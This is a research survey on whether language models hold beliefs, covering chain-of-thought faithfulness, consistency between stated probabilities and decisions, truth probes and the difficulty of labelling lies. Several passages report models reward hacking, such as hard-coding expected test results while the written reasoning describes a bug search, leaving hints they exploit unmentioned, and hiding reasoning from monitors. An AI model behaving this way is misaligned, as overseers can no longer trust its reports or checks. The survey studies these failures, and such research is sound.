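importance of a step = P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing from before it).

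In a model's written reasoning about a geometry problem, two similar passages each suggested there might be a mistake. The first, about how the model had set up the problem, made no difference, while the second, about the position of one point, raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. AI judges that read such reasoning identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best achievable score. So even a careful reader may be unable to tell which of a model's stated reasons affected its answer.

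### Reading the answer early

If a model's answer is already settled when it starts writing, its chain can't be how it reached that answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to read the final answer from an unfinished chain in three ways:

- *Probe*: a small classifier learns to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity.
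- *Forced answering*: the researchers interrupt the model and make it choose an option at once.
- *Monitor*: another AI model reads only the text so far, and reports which answer it points to or that it doesn't yet point to one.

The researchers used 5,280 exam questions that mostly require recalling facts and 198 harder, graduate-level science questions. They trained the probes on questions from the easier set, then tested them on 528 other easier questions and 157 harder ones.

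On the easier questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the monitor could do so only later. On the harder questions, all three started near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured this difference by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose as the chain went on. A gap near 0 between the monitor and the probe means that the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the model's internal activity did.

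| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is striking for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, which still had a sizeable gap on the harder questions.

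Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when a model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that can already be predicted from its internal activity. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", a probe that predicts the answer from this activity was more than 90 per cent confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence never changed. On the easier questions, stopping the model as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident cut the text by 68 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the model's original performance.

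"Performative" may be too strong for some of these chains. A person who is 90 per cent sure of an answer may still go through the options to check it, and a careful writer may save her conclusion for the end. Both would look performative by this measure. The results give stronger support to the claim that the text is a poor guide to *when* the model settled on its answer.

Boppana and colleagues also looked at places where the text changed course, such as when the model backtracked or suddenly realised something. If these changes were only for show, they should be just as common when the answer was never in doubt. On the easier questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains. Those chains contained about 20 changes of course per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the others. Most of the changes therefore came in responses where the model's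 internal state was less settled or really did shift. This is good evidence that many of them were genuine, but the claim in the paper's summary that they occur "almost exclusively" in such responses is too strong.

The timing is less clear, with no consistent pattern across models and questions. When a question about Python depended on the difference between two versions of the language, DeepSeek-R1's text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow internal shifts on the easier questions, while changes in GPT-OSS-120B's text tended to come before them. In GPT-OSS-120B's case, writing the words may have helped to change the answer.

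### When the task needs written reasoning

A model that can answer immediately doesn't need its chain of thought, and following a professor's hint doesn't require one either. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that the chain should be more informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, together with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer. Others needed working out, such as an email saying that the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. In the brainteaser, a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta, leaving 8 inches, so the pasta was 11 inches long and the answer to the original problem is 15.

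METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning. It found only three in which the written reasoning plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue. METR also used another AI model, which was not shown the clues, to detect from the written reasoning whether a clue had been used. This detector caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that did not. The detector did about as well when the clues were simple enough to use without written reasoning.

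*Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly concluded that chains are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task. The results of altering steps and of reading answers early also fit this conclusion. Researchers using quite different methods thus agree that chains are better evidence of how a model reached its answer on hard tasks than on easy ones.

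METR's low count of unfaithful chains depends on a relaxed definition. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the chain says the model dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. METR counts this as faithful on the relaxed definition, because the chain shows the main steps, but not on a stricter one that requires the chain to mention the clue. On the strict definition, models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex. The mention of a dream would be enough to alert a supervisor, but anyone who believed it would be wrong about where the answer came from.

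METR also had to write a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time. The prompt may have encouraged the models to mention clues more often than usual, although the results held up under modest attempts to make the models hide what they were doing. A more basic limit is that many influences can affect an answer without any step-by-step reasoning. A model can favour the first option or agree with a flattering user without mentioning it, even while it writes out every step of a long calculation.

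### Measures that disagree

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short account of a complicated process leaves things out. They ran two other tests on chains that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, and in the other, they retrained the model to forget the content of a particular step. Each time, they checked whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the chains passed one of these tests.

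This seems right as a warning against relying on a single test, but it does not show that the chains are faithful. If removing a chain changes the answer, the chain mattered, but it may still have left out other things that mattered. A hint that reversed the answer is an important factor, so a chain that omits it can meet Barez and colleagues' requirement of causal dependence and still fail their requirement of completeness.

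Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question many times. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains would mention it was close to 90 per cent for one small model and below 50 per cent for two others. More attempts hardly raised this chance when the researchers put the hint in a data field or marked the suggested answer with black squares. They take the improvement with the professor's hint as a sign that the chains had been incomplete. But a model that mentioned a hint in only 13 per cent of its chains would still mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), even though someone who read a single chain would usually find no mention of it.

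Their most interesting finding is that a hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought without appearing in it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write favourable things about option A, and those sentences might then lead it to choose A. On Mele's account, the father with the whisky bottle is similar, because his wish for a sober son makes him dwell on the good evenings. In both cases the stated reasons support the conclusion, but they leave out why the model or the father came up with those reasons and not others.

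Jia, Benton and Easley tried to avoid planting a hint for every test. They ask whether the question still helps to predict the answer once we have the model's chain of thought. If the chain is complete, the question should add almost no information, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where P is the question as the model received it, A the answer and C the chain. They also test whether the chain alone makes the answer predictable and whether the model uses it. Some of their measures, like the hint test, rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. But a measure that compares a model's answers with and without access to its chain gave the opposite ranking.

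### What training does to stated reasons

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model little incentive to explain itself candidly. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that this training made models mention hints somewhat more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

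Training that puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning can backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run of this kind in which the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Jia, Benton and Easley keep the rewards the same but change how the model learns from them. In one of their tasks, a model must repair faulty code and is rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. It can cheat by storing the expected results in a table, while its chain of thought describes a careful search for the bug. They weakened the direct link between question and answer during training so that the model would learn to reach its answers through the chain of thought. This made the cheating more visible there.

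*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others. For example, a model trained to mention hints might report a professor's opinion whenever the prompt includes one, but still not mention when the order of the options affected its answer.

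## Do AI models' statements and choices fit one set of beliefs?

A model that misdescribes how it reached an answer may still have a steady opinion and act on it. Suppose it puts the chance that a patient has kidney disease at 60 per cent, then turns down a bet that would win two points if she has it and lose one if she doesn't. The bet is worth taking at any probability above a third. The model may have no belief about the patient, in which case its two answers are unrelated, or it may have one and be bad at turning it into numbers and decisions, as people often are.

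Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether a model's statements and choices fit one set of beliefs, in the spirit of interpretationism. They suppose that all of a model's answers about a case depend on one hidden number, its degree of belief. They infer this number from some of the answers and check how well it predicts the rest.

### One number behind sixteen answers

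There were three kinds of cases. Some were profiles of real patients from an American health survey, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Others were transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the question was whether a particular player was one. The rest described social-science experiments, and the question was which of two groups would have the higher average result.

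Nine models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases of each kind. Three questions asked how likely something was: as a number, in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were decisions with explicit instructions or stakes, in matched sets of three that call for the same choice. One set for the kidney patients went as follows, where p is the probability of disease:

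- *Threshold*: screen the patient if p is at least 33.3 per cent.
- *Bet*: win 2 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 if not. The average gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so the bet is worth taking if p is above 1/3.
- *Costs*: missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Not screening costs 2p on average and screening costs 1 − p, so screening is better if p is above 1/3.

The other sets replace the 2 with 4, 9 or 19, which lowers the threshold to 20, 10 or 5 per cent.

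A single number could "predict" any behaviour if it worked as a code, with 0.5731 standing for one list of sixteen answers and 0.5732 for another. Smolin and Wilder prevent this with two constraints that *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had derived for agents that roughly maximise expected utility.

One constraint is that the number must carry all the information that the answers share. If an observer already knows it, hearing that the model accepted the bet should not help her guess whether it also recommended screening. The other is that choices must rise with the number, so that a higher degree of belief always makes the model more likely to screen the patient or vote against the player. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder use the formula

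odds of "yes" = c × (z / (1 − z))ᵇ,

where z is the hidden number, and b and c are positive constants that they estimate separately for each question. If b is 2 and c is 4, for example, the model says yes 20 per cent of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is 1/3, and 80 per cent of the time when z is 0.5. A larger b makes the switch from no to yes more abrupt.

### How well the number predicts

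Smolin and Wilder estimated these constants from about four fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. They inferred z from the three questions about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5.

Capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker ones much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, so there was no sign that the answers also reflected a separate trait, such as a general caution that varied from case to case. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate in situations that had not been used to fit the formula. A formula fitted to thresholds and costs could predict how a model would bet, and one fitted to patients and Werewolf players could predict decisions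 about experiments.

Asking all the questions was usually unnecessary. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

Weaker models also showed *framing effects*: they treated equivalent decisions differently depending on how they were presented. They often needed to be surer before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models, whose actual thresholds were close to the ones in their instructions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities, just as someone may be able to tell which of two rooms is warmer without reliably judging the temperature of either.

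High concordance scores are easier to achieve than they look. Each question has its own constants, so a model that always waited for a probability of 60 per cent when told to act at 33 per cent would still put the patients in the right order. Comparing thresholds is a better test of whether a model does what its stated probability implies.

That comparison needs a scale for z, which can't be inferred from choices for the same reason that the ice-cream seller's bets fitted any credence in rain. Smolin and Wilder take the scale from the stated probabilities, which they assume equal z on average. If a model consistently overstated the risk of disease, it would look like an honest model that was slow to recommend screening. So the method checks whether self-reports fit the model's choices, rather than replacing them with something more secure.

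The questions also made it easy for the model to be consistent. Each included an instruction to reason before answering, and many came close to instructing the model to estimate a probability and apply a rule. A capable model could write out those steps all sixteen times. The close agreement among the sixteen estimates is still informative.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, had reached a much less favourable conclusion after testing seven slightly older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models for forecasts on 366 questions from a prediction website, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Separately, they showed the models the market's probability (45.4 per cent for that question) and told them to bet up to $100 based on their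 own estimate.

A model that thinks an event more likely than the market does should bet that it will happen. Each model bet on the side its forecast favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. The task itself was not too hard for them, since all the models except Gemma, a small one, bet on the right side every time when the event was a fair coin toss.

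The models saw the market's probability only when they came to bet, and learning from it would be reasonable but does not explain why they changed sides. A model that had said 70 per cent and then saw 45 might lower its estimate to 55, but it should then bet less money on the same event. More likely, the models formed new estimates because the instructions for the bet told them to form their own. But if the new estimates were only noisier versions of the first, the models should have bet on the side their first estimates favoured at least half the time, and they did so less often. Their bets also hardly depended on whether Pal and colleagues told them to value money in proportion to its amount or to be more cautious. Something fairly stable seems to have guided the bets, but it was not the confidence that the researchers had measured.

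The models did better in two other experiments, though not well. In one, Pal and colleagues let them look up the answers to trivia questions if they were unsure. In the other, they told the models that their answer was wrong. A consistent model should look things up more often when its confidence is low and keep its answers more often when its confidence is high. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 when challenged, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44.

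*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure when models could decline to answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, but they mostly did not act on it and kept answering when the penalties were high.

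### When a decision reveals more than the report

Yamin and colleagues compared AI models' stated probabilities with their decisions in four kinds of medical case: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and persistent crying in babies and children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that asking about a belief could not alter the choice, as it can when someone offers a person a bet.

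The main test needs no assumption about how the model weighs missed cases against false alarms. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and diagnoses it in 20 of them. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses, those 20 should be no more likely to have the disease than the other 80. If a higher proportion of the 20 have it, the model's diagnoses draw on information that its stated probability leaves out.

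All four models failed the test on all four kinds of case, but the failures were often small. Using a model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 to 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. The models usually became more likely to diagnose a condition as their stated probability rose, and only one of the 16 combinations of model and condition clearly broke this pattern.

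A model could fail the main test without holding anything back. If it were readier to diagnose older patients for some reason other than their risk, and older patients were in fact ill more often, its decisions would also add information. Yamin and colleagues say that no observer could distinguish this from a difference in belief, and they choose to count it as one. They also acknowledge that passing would show only that a rational agent could hold the reported belief and behave as the model does, and that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver might pass too.

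They also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives smokers a 30 per cent chance of a disease and non-smokers 10 per cent, and thinks half the patients smoke, it should give 20 per cent for a patient when it doesn't know whether they smoke. The models did poorly at this, including some whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities quite well.

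### Changing beliefs in response to evidence

When a rational agent learns something, it should also change its beliefs by the amount Bayes' rule specifies. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and 20 per cent of those who don't. Out of 100 patients, 8 will be ill and test positive, and 18 will be healthy and test positive, so a positive result should raise the probability of disease to 8/26, or about 31 per cent.

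Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule when they take in evidence by different methods. With some methods, the models were nearly Bayesian, while with others they seemed to rely on a learnt rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results, which can happen when a model's assumptions are wrong. For example, if a model greatly underestimates how often healthy people test positive, an exact calculation will make it too sure that a patient is ill, and a cruder rule may come closer to the truth. When a model uses such a rule, an observer who works out what follows from its stated probabilities would predict its behaviour badly.

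Other studies suggest that models' beliefs are more coherent when the models reason before answering and become less coherent over long interactions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models that did not reason before answering failed to update their beliefs accurately, even in a simple setting where the correct answer could be calculated directly. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models looked for the best option in biochemical tasks, and the beliefs they stated agreed well with those researchers inferred from their choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates drifted further from Bayes' rule as a strategic interaction went on.

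### Models, tasks or measures?

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder gave weak and strong models the same questions, and the strong ones were more consistent. Pal and colleagues tested none of the newest models. But capability can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o mini was more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro when challenged. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its success rate, can't be the whole explanation either. Across Pal and colleagues' experiments, its average correlation with how consistently a model acted was only 0.17.

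How well a model's choices match its stated confidence probably also depends on the task. Developers train models to answer questions and to be agreeable, so a model may answer when it should decline, or give in to a user, regardless of its confidence. It has presumably had much less training in deciding whether to screen a stranger for kidney disease. None of these studies let the newest models look things up or be talked out of an answer, so it is unclear whether these habits still override their stated confidence.

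The choice of measure can reverse the result even for the same model and task. Pal and colleagues measured the confidence of one of Meta's small Llama models in two ways. They asked it whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true", and they asked the original question 100 times and counted how often it gave the same answer. On one set of factual questions, Llama's consistency when challenged was −0.89 by the first measure and +0.64 by the second. Its behaviour was the same in both cases, so at least one measure was a poor guide to whatever confidence it acted on.

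The studies also differ in what they count as a mismatch. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the ideal bet for one measured confidence. Yamin and colleagues test whether a stated probability contains all the information the model uses. Smolin and Wilder treat the stated probability as one of several imperfect measures of the belief. If a model's estimates vary a little each time, its decisions will contain information that any single report lacks, so it will fail Yamin and colleagues' test but do well on Smolin and Wilder's. This may explain most of the conflict between those two studies. It less easily explains the models whose bets went against their forecasts more than half the time, and for those models it seems wrong to treat the forecast as the belief behind the bet.

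### Who holds the belief?

Researchers who ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another assume that the same agent answers both times. Philosophers have suggested that this agent could be the trained model, which is the same in every conversation, or an *instance*, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. It could also be something in between, such as the model while it plays a certain character, or *persona*. Smolin and Wilder cite Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin's *Where is the mind?* (2026), along with work by David Chalmers and by Goldstein and Lederman, for these distinctions. Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle which of these is the agent, but they show that part of the question can be measured.

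They took 30 cases of each kind and had a model reason about the question in each case five times without giving a figure. They then asked for a probability five separate times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 25 answers per case. One Werewolf transcript stops on the first day, when a player called Charlie has just asked everyone to name a suspect. Different runs could easily come to different views of Jamie, who hasn't spoken yet.

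The piece of reasoning that an answer continued typically explained about half of the variation between answers to the same case. It should have made no difference if beliefs belonged only to the trained model. The reasoning also affected decisions. Answers predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same piece of reasoning. But even answers from a different run predicted the decisions fairly well, so the runs had a good deal in common.

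Half of the variation may be a small amount. If all 25 answers lie between 20 and 30 per cent, they differ little from run to run, whatever the source of the differences. Smolin and Wilder also tested this on only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, neither among the strongest.

The model's five pieces of reasoning about Jamie don't come one after another, so none of them replaces the others the way a person's new conclusion replaces her old one when she changes her mind. It seems most accurate to say that the trained model tends to suspect Jamie to about a certain degree, and that each instance has its own more definite view. This fits the findings of *From Prompts to Posteriors*, in which strong models' probabilities were mostly coherent within one dialogue but often broke basic rules across conversations, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the alternatives must add up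 to 1. Part of the reason may be that in a single dialogue the model can see its earlier answers and make the later ones fit.

Personas are harder to assess. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Google's Gemini instructions saying that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini kept calling itself Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. This did not happen when the instructions said to *pretend* to be Qwen, or named an obviously fictional character. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself.

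One could say instead that the Qwen persona believed this and Gemini did not. But the two descriptions predict the same answers in that conversation, unless something Gemini "knows" about itself affects its answers. It is better to ascribe the belief to the instance, because that implies nothing about what Gemini would say elsewhere.

### Why lies are hard to label

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so detecting lies requires establishing what the speaker believes. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to test deception detectors on reliable examples of models trying to deceive someone. They argue that researchers don't yet have such examples, for three main reasons.

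Behaviour that misleads people can be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, then play in the garden. It may have a theory about what its owner thinks, or it may only have learnt that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learnt to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while another system penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to summarise the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been hiding its reasons, or it might just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people.

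Role-play is another obstacle, and their example is MASK, a benchmark that Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025 to measure how readily models lie. In one scenario, the model is told that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and that there has been an incident nobody else knows about. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, then assured him that it was. MASK counts this as dishonest because the answer contradicts a fact in the instructions. But a model that describes its own adrenaline seems to be writing fiction, and its false answer would then be no more a lie than an actor's lines on stage.

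Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to meet the scenarios' instructions in real use. Three of the four rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than instructions written by real users. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever wrote the instructions, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. Smith and colleagues point out that asking about realism may itself raise a doubt that the model didn't have while it was playing the guard. However, Gemini's behaviour also suggested that it treated the scenarios as roleplay. It almost always dropped the character when the researchers followed a MASK scenario with "You can stop roleplaying now", but it seldom did so when it had been told it was Qwen.

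The remaining obstacle is that a change of context can change a model's belief, as in the Qwen example. A researcher who knew only that Gemini calls itself Gemini in other conversations would record "I am Qwen" as a lie. Researchers usually label lies by asking a model what it believes in a neutral conversation and checking whether it contradicts this under pressure. That works only if the belief stays the same in between, and Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment shows that even a fresh piece of reasoning can shift it.

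Smith and colleagues accept Dennett's view of belief but think it is harder to apply to language models than to animals. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can work out what it believes from what it does, but it isn't clear what a model wants, if anything. And in an ordinary conversation, a model's only actions are more words. The same is true in most experiments on belief. When a model writes "Accept the bet", it stakes nothing, so the test compares one statement with another. A model that can run programs or search files has more opportunity to act contrary to what it says.

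### Models that suspect a test

Much of the evidence about models' beliefs comes from tests, and a model may recognise one. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to recognise the MASK scenarios as a test when it guessed that AI researchers had written them, though only after someone asked. Developers often have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs in these tests that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

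A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. But if it suspected a test nearly every time, the researchers would have almost no examples of how it behaves when it doesn't, like people who have only ever seen the Muscovite in public. Counting how often models express this suspicion wouldn't solve the problem, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its behaviour.

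The suspicion also changes which beliefs we should ascribe. A guard who says "the east wing is on fire" during what he thinks is a fire drill isn't lying, even if he is wrong about the drill and the President really wants to know. Similarly, a model that says something false in a scenario it thinks is made up gives little evidence about whether it would lie to a user it thought was real.

How much this matters depends on the belief. The possibility that researchers are watching gives a model no obvious reason to misstate a stranger's risk of kidney disease, so the results on medical cases probably still hold. It gives a model more reason to misstate whether it would disable a monitoring system, because its developers may use that answer to decide whether to release it.

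## Can beliefs be found inside an AI model?

A model that suspects it is being tested may change what it writes and does, but researchers can also examine its internal activity, which consists of numbers they can record in full and alter. Nobody could examine the Muscovite's brain this way to learn his opinion of the purges. If believing something means having the right internal representation, as representationalists hold, these numbers should be excellent evidence of what a model believes.

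As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations. Other researchers have trained probes to classify sentences as true or false, hoping to learn what the model believes.

### Training a probe

Researchers start with sentences they know are true or false. They run each one through the model and keep the activation from one layer, usually at the last word. The probe receives only these activations and the true-or-false labels. A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but two invented numbers are enough to show the method.

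| Sentence | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| China is bigger than the Vatican | True | (6, 3) |
| Oslo is in Norway | True | (4, 1) |
| Russia is smaller than Hungary | False | (1, 3) |
| Lima is in Kenya | False | (1, 1) |

The simplest kind of probe compares averages. The activations for the true sentences average (5, 2), and those for the false ones average (1, 2). The difference between them, (4, 0), is the *truth direction*. Its second number is 0, so the probe uses only the first number of each activation, with a cutoff of 3, halfway between 1 and 5. If "Cairo is in Egypt" produces the activation (5, 3), the probe classifies it as true, because 5 is above 3. Another common method, logistic regression, gives each number in the activation a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the sentence is true.

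Researchers then test the probe on sentences they did not use to train it. Sentences on a new subject make a better test, because a probe trained and tested only on sentences about cities may have learnt something that applies only to cities.

### Sentences with "not" in them

The labels reflect what researchers think is true, which may not be what the model thinks. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to do without them. They wrote each question as a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and looked for a direction that gave the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that made this sum small:

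[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for being undecided. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. But a probe could also satisfy the formula by tracking some other property that only one statement in each pair has. A probe that tracked what most people would say would often satisfy it just as well.

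In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled affirmative sentences. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that the probes' success did not carry over to negated sentences, such as "Oslo is not in Norway", so the probes had not detected truth in general. Friedman and Duede (2026) review this work in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*.

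Later results were better. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that sufficiently large models have a clear truth direction, which works across different sets of sentences. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions instead of one. The general direction, g, separates true from false sentences of both kinds. The other direction, p, reverses when a sentence contains a negation. Measured from the average activation, a sentence then lies roughly at

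- t(g + p) if it is affirmative, and
- t(g − p) if it is negated,

where t is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one.

This shows how the earlier probes could fail. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns g + p as its truth direction. On a negated sentence, its score is t(g + p)·(g − p), which equals t(|g|² − |p|²). If p is longer than g, true negated sentences get negative scores and false ones get positive scores. Training on both kinds of sentence lets researchers separate g from p.

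### Four conditions for a belief

A state that distinguishes true sentences from false ones is not necessarily a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that it should meet:

- *Accuracy*: the state should be correct where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Probes have found states that do well on simple factual sentences.
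- *Coherence*: the states should fit together, so that the model does not represent both a sentence and its negation as true. Newer probes handle negation better, but the evidence on more complicated logical relations is thinner.
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state should represent truth on different subjects. Marks and Tegmark's results and Bürger and colleagues' results support this for simple statements.
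- *Use*: the model should use the state to produce its output. Friedman and Duede report that philosophers who have reviewed the recent evidence find it unclear on this point.

A model, like a person, can have false beliefs, so the accuracy requirement applies only to things the model should know. If a state were wrong about the location of Oslo as often as it was right, we would have little reason to think it represented where Oslo is.

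### What editing adds to reading

A model's activations may carry information about truth that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) illustrates the problem with Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody described the rules or the board to it. Probes trained on its activations could still identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. But perhaps the activations recorded only the moves, and the probes had learnt during their own training to compute the board from them.

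Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations. If the model used what the probe had found, changing a square in the activations should change which moves the model predicted, and it did. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar test for grammar. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers edit its representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that representation. Marks and Tegmark made similar edits to models' representations of truth, and could make the models treat true statements as false and false ones as true.

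Editing a model's internal state can show that the state affects its answers, but not what the state represents. Friedman and Duede point out that "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" would apply to nearly the same sentences as "true". A historian of astronomy can sort sentences by whether Ptolemy would have accepted them, without accepting them herself. Similarly, information about what people believe would help a model predict what they write, and editing that information might change its answers as much as editing one of the model's own beliefs would.

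Some of these properties are easy to separate from truth. Many people think that humans use only a tenth of their brains, so a model with accurate information should represent this claim as widely believed but false. Expert opinion is much harder to separate, because researchers rely on experts for their labels. To do it, researchers would need questions that experts had answered incorrectly and the model had answered correctly. The choice of concepts matters even in Othello, where describing each piece as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white, gave very different results.

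### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede also object that even if a probe found a state that met all four conditions, the state might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls *acceptance* rather than belief. To accept a proposition is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer who doubts her client's innocence may still accept it while she plans the trial. What she accepts affects what she says, has to be reasonably coherent, and can concern any subject. Many states that pass as beliefs would therefore also pass as acceptances.

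Philosophers expect a belief to respond to evidence and otherwise stay the same across contexts, while an acceptance also depends on what is at stake. If a lawyer takes her client's innocence for granted in court but would not let him look after her children, she probably accepts that he is innocent without believing it. Friedman and Duede argue that probes trained on true and false sentences are too crude to detect this difference, and that researchers must observe how a model behaves across many contexts. They suggest varying the model's training and instructions, the kinds of request it receives, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see.

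They support this with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers first studied them by applying signals to the whole fish. They did not realise until they watched the fish hunt that broad signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

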